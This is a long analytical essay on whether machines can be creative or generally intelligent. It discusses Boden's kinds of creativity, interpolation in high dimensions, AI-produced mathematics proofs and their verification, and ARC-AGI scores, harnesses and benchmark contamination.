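If performance needs living tissue, some mental function should fail whenever an accurate digital part replaces the tissue responsible for it. Researchers would have to define "accurate" before the experiment, for example as matching the recorded signals of healthy tissue to within their normal variation. Otherwise, supporters of machine understanding could blame any failure on an inaccurate part, and critics could dismiss any success by saying the important tissue was still in place.

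The failure of a digital implant would not be enough to show that living tissue is needed, because implants also fail for ordinary reasons such as scarring and poor electrical contact. The researchers would need to compare the digital part with a transplant of living neurons and with an analogue chip that had the same connections. If only the transplant worked, however closely the chips matched healthy signals, that would be strong evidence for the biological view. If the analogue chip also worked and only the digital part failed, the problem would be digital processing rather than the lack of living tissue.

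Biologists have already done something like this on a very small scale. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues disrupted the rhythm of a circuit of neurons that controls movements in a lobster's stomach. When they connected an electronic neuron to the circuit, the normal rhythm returned. The electronic neuron was analogue, so the experiment supports the case for silicon but didn't test digital processing. Cochlear implants, which do use digital processors, take over from damaged sensory cells in the inner ear. Many people who have them can follow speech, but the understanding still happens in living brain tissue.

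No experiment has replaced a part of the brain that does anything like reasoning, so the strongest version of the biological view has not yet been tested in the tissue where it matters most. Such a replacement would require recording from and stimulating millions of neurons individually, and the largest current devices reach thousands. A failed implant would not settle what machines can do in general, because a machine can be intelligent without being able to replace part of a human brain.

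## Is the missing step needed for creativity?

A machine that lacked some step in human thinking might still do creative work in another way. The claim that creativity requires the missing step implies that no other way exists. The arguments about uncomputability, learning and living tissue don't establish this. The claim needs separate evidence and a definition of creativity that doesn't specify how the maker works.

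### Novelty, value and three kinds of creativity

Researchers usually define creativity as the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable, so typing a random string of letters or copying a good poem doesn't count. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, author of *The Creative Mind* (1990), added that the result should be surprising. She also distinguished ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to history. A child who notices that adding up the odd numbers in order always gives a square (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, for example) has an idea that is new only to its maker, because the ancient Greeks already knew it.

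Nobody has read everything a language model learned from, so it is hard to tell whether an idea is new to the model. Experts can more easily check whether anyone has had it before.

Boden also described three kinds of creativity:

| Kind | What the maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining | Joins familiar ideas that people rarely put together | Comparing an atom to a solar system |
| Exploring | Finds something new within an existing style or set of rules | Proving a new theorem from Euclid's axioms |
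| Transforming | Changes the rules, which makes new ideas possible | Replacing Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which led to hyperbolic geometry |

People who say creativity needs human understanding often have the third kind in mind, but they usually draw conclusions about creativity in general. Much of what novelists, designers and scientists do is combining and exploring.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

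The English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In his 1950 paper, Turing pointed out that the Engine would have been a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have run a program that learned, a possibility Lovelace had no reason to think of.

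Turing then considered the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that people can't be sure their own original work didn't simply grow out of what they were taught. He also considered a variant, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do.

The reply about surprise is weak, because even a pocket calculator can surprise someone who expected a different answer. The point about learning is much stronger, because developers know how to order a computer to train a network but not how to order it to prove a particular unproved conjecture. If the trained network proves one, Lovelace's description no longer fits.

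### The necessity argument

The modern version of the objection concerns learning rather than programming:

1. Creative work goes beyond what its maker has learned.
2. Only the missing step lets anyone or anything go beyond what it has learned.
3. No machine can carry out the missing step.
4. Therefore, no machine can do creative work.

The first two premises make up the implied claim for creativity, and the third is the direct claim. *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (Heninger, 2024) defends a version of this argument. The "span" is every possible recombination of the ideas that anyone has had so far. Heninger claims that people can add ideas from outside the span, while neural networks can only recombine what is in their design, training data and input.

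One of Heninger's examples is Nicaraguan Sign Language. A school for deaf children opened in 1977 with 40 pupils and no teachers who could sign. By 1983 it had 400 pupils, and when the school later brought in an American linguist, she found that the pupils had invented a language with its own grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar so quickly by searching through possible gestures. That seems right, but it may only mean that children are born with a strong bias towards language. The example doesn't rule out a network with a suitable bias.

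A bigger problem is that what counts as recombination depends on which units are being combined. Grandmasters learned from chess programs the value of advancing the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game. The strategy was new, but it was also a recombination of legal moves. Every English novel likewise recombines the same 26 letters. Heninger recognises the difficulty and replies that some sets of combinations are too large to search. But this changes the claim from "machines can't reach new ideas" to "machines can't find the good ones in time". The second claim depends on how well a machine can judge what is worth trying.

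The first premise is similarly ambiguous. If "going beyond" means producing something new, the premise is true by definition. If it means using ingredients that nobody had before, the premise excludes most of Boden's first two kinds of creativity, including a lot of admired human work.

### Interpolation and the convex hull

Many people express the second premise geometrically. They say that machines only interpolate, meaning that they fill the gaps between their training examples. To test this, one can write each example as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture. Each example is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers in the list. A convex combination of the points *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub> is a weighted average,

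*x* = α<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>N</sub>*x*<sub>N</sub>,

where no weight α<sub>i</sub> is negative and the weights add up to 1. The convex hull is the set of all such averages. For the numbers 2, 5 and 9, it is everything from 2 to 9. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolation if it lies in the hull of the training data and as extrapolation if it doesn't.

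With many dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the hull of the training examples. Suppose 99 training examples and one new example come at random from the same source. On any one measurement, the new example has a 1% chance of being the lowest of the hundred and a 1% chance of being the highest, so it falls within the training range 98% of the time. To be in the hull, it has to fall within the range on every measurement. If the measurements are independent, the chance of that is 0.98<sup>*d*</sup> for *d* measurements, which is 82% for 10, 13% for 100 and about 0.004% for 500. The chance of being in the hull is lower still, because the hull leaves out the corners of the box that these ranges form.

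More data helps little. For points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that it takes more than roughly 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d* examples before new points usually fall inside. The theorem holds as *d* grows without limit, but as a rough guide it gives about 50 examples for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100.

They also tested three collections of images. They reduced each image to a few random weighted sums of its pixels and measured the percentage of test images that fell in the hull of the training images.

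| Collection | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 81% | 48% | 22% |

The original images have between several hundred and about 150,000 dimensions, so a network that classifies new ones correctly is almost always extrapolating. If "going beyond what was learned" means leaving the convex hull, ordinary networks do it routinely, and the second premise is false.

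This does not make them creative, because a new point can lie outside the hull whether or not it is any good. A screen of random static lies outside the hull of all the photographs ever taken, and so does next year's best photograph. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network performs.

The result also depends on which numbers are used to describe the images. A town halfway along a curved coast road is between two others for a driver, but not on the straight line between them on a map. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied the 128-neuron last layer of small image classifiers. Four to eight numbers were enough to describe the layer's activity without losing accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull. Accuracy also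 depended on how close a test image was to the training examples. This is closer to what sceptics mean by interpolation, though these classifiers are much simpler than a language model.

### Predicting in a new dimension

Sceptics may have something more radical than extrapolation in mind. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord 2024) uses "hyperpolation" for predictions that fall outside the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space containing all the data. Ord connects it with Boden's transforming, since both involve a new dimension.

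Such predictions sound impossible, but one of Ord's examples shows how they can work. A lamp throws a patch of light on a wall, and the edge of the patch follows the curve

*f*(*x*) = √(*x*² + 1).

All the data come from the wall, but the curve is a slice, at *y* = 1, through the cone *f*(*x*, *y*) = √(*x*² + *y*²). Someone who guesses the cone can predict where the edge would fall on a wall twice as far away. It would move from 1 to 2 at *x* = 0, and from about 1.41 to about 2.24 at *x* = 1. The prediction is possible because the whole cone is simpler than the slice anyone has seen. Computers can look for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, at least when someone has specified the range of possible explanations. Heninger objects that in real discoveries nobody knows in advance what the extra dimension is.

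Ord also explains how evolution reached new dimensions. Mutations can change any part of a genome, so they can eventually produce organisms unlike any before, and the environment tests each one. Eyes and wings evolved without anything understanding optics or flight. Random change and a reliable test are therefore enough to produce something unlike what came before, which refutes the second premise in its general form. A critic can still say that evolution is extremely slow, and that creativity at a useful speed requires human understanding.

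In 2024 Ord thought AI systems were bad at this kind of generalisation, partly because general-purpose models seemed not to have produced any new results in mathematics or science. They have since produced some.

### Blind-judged writing and research ideas

Judges may mark down work that they know came from a machine, so well-designed studies hide the source. In October 2025 Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon published *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked three AI systems and writers with graduate training to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing the source of either.

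Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the AI systems worked only from prompts. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts favoured the AI's writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

These readers were judging value, but the task was imitation, so the study provides little evidence about novelty. Aaronson distinguished novelty from technical skill in his 2024 talk. An AI that wrote 5,000 more songs like "Yesterday" would match the Beatles' technical skill, but most people would then ask whether it would have decided to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it.

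Studies of research ideas come closer to testing novelty. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Some wrote project proposals, and others reviewed a mixture of human and AI proposals, all edited into the same style. Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible. Only about 5% of the thousands of raw ideas the system generated were distinct from one another.

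A proposal can look exciting and still fail, so the same three researchers ran a second study in 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. Blind reviewers then scored the papers. Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, and the AI's original lead disappeared. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is now useful mainly for what it shows about method. Reviewers can judge novelty from a page of text, but they often need a finished project to judge value.

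Creativity can also fail across a group. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were also more alike. If a thousand people ask the same model for an original plot, each may get a good one, but together they may end up with fewer different plots than if they had worked alone.

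### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test the implied claim because a solution to an open problem is new to everyone, and a computer can check many proofs. It also suits systems that generate many candidates and keep those that pass a check. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with programs that a language model writes and modifies. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems by May 2025. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36.

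Claims that a model has found something new still need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of these problems, did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A more careful test followed in September 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes 68 problems that Bloom chose from 652 open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would be worth publishing in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

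GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The original and extra attempts together cost over $220,000. No solution existed when the models' training ended, so they could not have memorised one. Such discoveries were therefore real but rare, although having to write everything in Lean made the task harder.

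*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI. On 6 October, the company had published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, mostly the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calculates that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the company claimed some progress on roughly one in eleven. It claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%.

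About 42% of the main results have complete proofs in Lean that a computer has checked. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, after finding a sign error in one that also undermined the other two. OpenAI repaired 14 more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cited the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

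A Lean check also guarantees only the statement in the code. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably contains a different solution from the paper's.

Two later claims concern even more famous problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. At the end of that month, Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) reported that the proof was still being assessed, though some Lean experts had complete confidence in it, while 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that researchers had verified it.

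The other claim is OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical structure. A committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied with the proof. But the physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly excludes.

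A single important and original proof by a machine would refute the conclusion that no machine can do creative work. The Erdős problems alone provide enough evidence to refute it, at least for exploring. At least one premise of the necessity argument must then be false, but the proofs don't show whether creative mathematics can do without the missing step or the machine carries it out.

A defender can fall back on transforming. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a very important milestone, but he guesses that the second half of the problem is far off because there is no comparable earlier work to build on. Woit likewise sees few new ideas in OpenAI's material. The number theorist Ana Caraiani regards the reported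 Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, since it rests on structures that people built. Most human proofs also build on earlier work, so this reliance does not distinguish machines from mathematicians.

Another complaint is that proofs are less valuable when people can't understand them. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his work, but he doubts that anyone understands the proof even now. Other experts found some of the manuscripts unreadable. If people value mathematics partly for explanations, a correct proof that nobody can follow is worth less than one that teaches them something. It is still worth a good deal, because other proofs can rely on its result.

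### Research without an automatic check

Machines have done less well where no program can tell a good result from a bad one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to measure a success rate, but the pattern resembles that in the studies of research ideas, where AI proposals looked better than the finished work.

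The biology claim that attracted most attention that autumn was Anthropic's announcement in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Researchers in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. If their account is right, the result may have been new to most readers but not Claude's discovery. Settling this would require the full record of what the researchers told Claude and when.

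### Who deserves the credit

People usually choose the question, and sometimes choosing it is most of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that often the only barrier is asking the right question and letting the model work. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, users of two other models reproduced one of the results in ordinary chat sessions. They knew from the announcement that the problem was within reach, which was a valuable clue.

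A doctoral student who proves a theorem that a supervisor suggested still gets credit for the proof. By the same standard, a model that proves a theorem on request has done the creative work of proving it, while the person who chose the problem has shown a different ability. Machines may also have this second ability. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suspect the model posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond on this point.

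Credit also depends on who selects the result. Aaronson notes that anyone can get a thousand more poems from an AI by asking again. If a person picks one to frame, they may deserve credit for that choice. This argument works better for art than for proofs, because a proof checker can reject failures without any taste. But correctness is only part of a proof's value. In December 2026, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying New Scientist, reported that one of OpenAI's proofs also settled a harder problem in computer science than the one it was meant for. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed this after publication.

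Earlier authors may also deserve some of the credit. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders often can't tell how much help the model had.

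### Training only on texts from before a discovery

A cleaner test would be to train a model only on texts from before a known discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the training texts at 1911 and seeing whether the model comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Heninger proposed similar tests to show what neural networks can't do. He would be surprised if an AI that knew only classical physics invented quantum mechanics by 2050, or if one that knew only Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry.

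In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple program only on summaries of materials science papers published before a chosen year. The program turned words into vectors and ranked materials by how close they were to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Its top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely as other unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics in the next five years. The program made these predictions from clues scattered across the papers, so at most it was combining existing ideas.

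A group in Zurich and Cologne has since built Ranke-4B, a family of language models for historians that includes one trained only on texts up to 1913. The 1913 model has four billion weights, which is very small by current standards, so if it failed to invent general relativity, that would be weak evidence about larger models.

A larger model would need more text than survives from before 1911, and later knowledge could leak in through modern introductions or wrongly dated scans. A researcher could also supply the main idea in the prompt, for example by asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time. And if the model writes a thousand theories, someone who knows the right one can pick it out.

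The judge should therefore use only facts from before the cut-off. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted. A program could accept any theory that gave this figure without a specially adjusted constant and agreed with other measurements of the time. Researchers could vary the cut-off year and the hints, and count how often models of the same size succeeded. A success without hints would be strong evidence that transforming doesn't require anything that machines lack. Failure would be harder to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity.

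## Is the missing step needed for general intelligence?

A machine that proves new theorems may still be a specialist. Whether general intelligence requires the missing step depends partly on how people define general intelligence, and the same machine can qualify under one of the main definitions but not under another.

### Three definitions

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by how well an agent does across all computable environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The score of an agent π is

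Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π),

where V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that needs a 10-digit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 digits has a weight of about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because K is uncomputable. The formula doesn't mention how the agent chooses its actions, so a missing step would matter only if it cost the agent rewards. An agent can also make up for total failure in some environments by doing very well in others.

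François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. Suppose two programs play a game equally well, one because its developers trained it on 20 million similar games and the other because it works out the rules quickly. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score for that game, but the second program is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

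Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a third definition in 2025, under which an AI is generally intelligent if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

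Imagine a machine that far outdoes people at everything its developers trained it for, but learns new tasks slowly and forgets them afterwards.

| Definition | Verdict on this machine |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Possibly more intelligent than any person, if its strengths earn enough reward |
| Chollet | Not very intelligent, however skilled it is |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not generally intelligent, because it lacks at least one of the ten abilities |

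The claim that the missing step is needed for general intelligence is most plausible under Chollet's definition, since learning quickly from little experience might well depend on one particular step. It is hardest to defend under Legg and Hutter's, where strengths elsewhere can offset almost any weakness. A critic therefore has to choose a definition before looking at the results.

### A ceiling or a delay

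If general intelligence requires the step and a machine can't carry it out, there must be tasks at which the machine never matches people. These should be unfamiliar tasks, because on familiar ones it can rely on what it has stored. Further training will make more tasks familiar, but on the rest, its scores should level off below the human level, however much data and computing power developers add. This ceiling would differ from a delay, in which scores stay low for years and then reach the human level.

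While scores are low, nobody can tell whether AI models have reached a limit or will improve later. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet wrote that the best GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on his own test, ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Anyone who concluded in mid-2024 that the models had reached a limit would have had four years of evidence for it, but would have been proved wrong within months.

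A critic who predicts a ceiling should therefore name the task, the score that machines won't exceed, the human score and the kind of machine, since a ceiling for one method may not apply to another. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models that don't reason at length before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning models, which run on the same digital chips, had passed that ceiling long before.

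As with creative work, a machine's success would refute the direct and implied claims only as a pair.

Aaronson predicts the opposite. His thesis is that AI of the current kind will equal the best human in any suitably objective contest within "a matter of years", if it has plenty of examples and nobody designed the contest to separate people from machines. He admits that the thesis contains "several weasel phrases" but calls it falsifiable, and he notes that objective contests may not cover everything people care about. The thesis has the same weakness as an unspecified ceiling, because "a matter of years" has no deadline. If the limit were ten years, for example, one long-running contest in which people stayed ahead would refute it.

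One result on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers, fits the thesis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of that name. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's tests don't meet Aaronson's conditions, which makes them harder for machines. They offer few examples, and their designers deliberately chose tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025), from the organisation that runs the tests, said that scaling up alone doesn't close the gaps the tests reveal.

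In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. People take about 30 seconds over an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds over an ARC-AGI-2 task, which may combine several rules. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

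ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the public ones.

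The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a machine that matches the person on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

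The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
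|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

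The score for Opus 4.6 is from the April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the 100% result. The November scores are not comparable with 62.7%. On the same results page, ARC Prize lists the earlier GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its score with the Provider Adapter.

### Two harnesses

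A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model determines what goes in its visible notes and carries those notes forward. The Provider Adapter also lets the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises long histories to fit the space available.

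OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

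That is a good reason to use the Standard harness to rank models, but a weaker one for comparing machines with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. Memory turned out to matter more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

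The choice of harness hardly matters for the direct claim, because the harness is part of the program that the computer runs. It would matter if the harness contained a person's solution. In one early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game by itself and 97.1% with a Duke University harness designed around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

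The designers also expected that an AI able to finish the games would still need many more actions than a person. That prediction failed within six months. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The result depends on what "efficient" means, though. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine can think for any length of time between moves. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at far greater expense. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

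ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most human work. This limits what the result shows, but critics who still expect a ceiling on machine ability will have to look for it in messier tasks.

### Contamination, faulty tests and optimising for the score

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising test scores are weak evidence of general ability. One reason they give is contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data. Another is that some tests are badly made. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

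Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software and automatic tests check each repair. The best models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

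Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but many of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs, which makes it look worse. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't establish that they were too high overall. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder replacement built from less accessible software. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this drop is due to harder problems rather than less contamination.

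They have similar complaints about other kinds of test. In multiple-choice exams, some models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects such contamination reliably in all settings. AI systems that grade other systems' answers tend to favour long ones. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This inflates scores even if nobody cheats. If 20 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the best of the 20 will look about 19 points better than it really is.

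The criticism applies most strongly to coding tests, multiple-choice exams and popularity rankings, but it also affects the first two ARC-AGI tests. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that colour 3 was green and colour 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses that code, but the prompt had not mentioned the code or the test. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that data from the earlier tests were well represented in the model. It adds that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, leaving very little in the real test unfamiliar. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are therefore weaker evidence of learning something new than they would have been in 2019.

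ARC-AGI-3 is better protected, because its private games differ from the public ones. But a company could still train a model on large numbers of home-made games in the same style, and outsiders can't check whether any company has. The rapid rise from 0.50% would be unsurprising whether it came from such training or from a general ability to learn games. Testing models on new games with a different kind of screen and different controls would help separate the two explanations, since a general ability should carry over to them.

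Contamination can't explain how AI has solved open problems. But Landgrebe and Smith can say that neither mathematics nor a game with fixed rules resembles the changing, non-ergodic situations they mean. This is a reasonable objection to treating these scores as proof of general intelligence. It also means the scores can't support Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about such situations.

### Apple's puzzle study

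Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) as a sign that reasoning models already fail on unfamiliar material. In that study, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.

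On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed almost completely. Near that point the reasoning models also began to produce shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers gave them the method for solving it. Many readers took these results to show a limit on what such models can do.

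Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, written partly as a joke and with an AI as co-author, that made two serious points. Some of the large Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models had room to print. And some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry a group across under certain restrictions, had no solution, so no model could have solved them. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solved the 15-disk tower.

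Lack of space doesn't explain all the failures. A 10-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, which fit easily, but models were already failing at about that size. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks. But when the river crossings were solvable, the models could handle more than 100 pairs of travellers.

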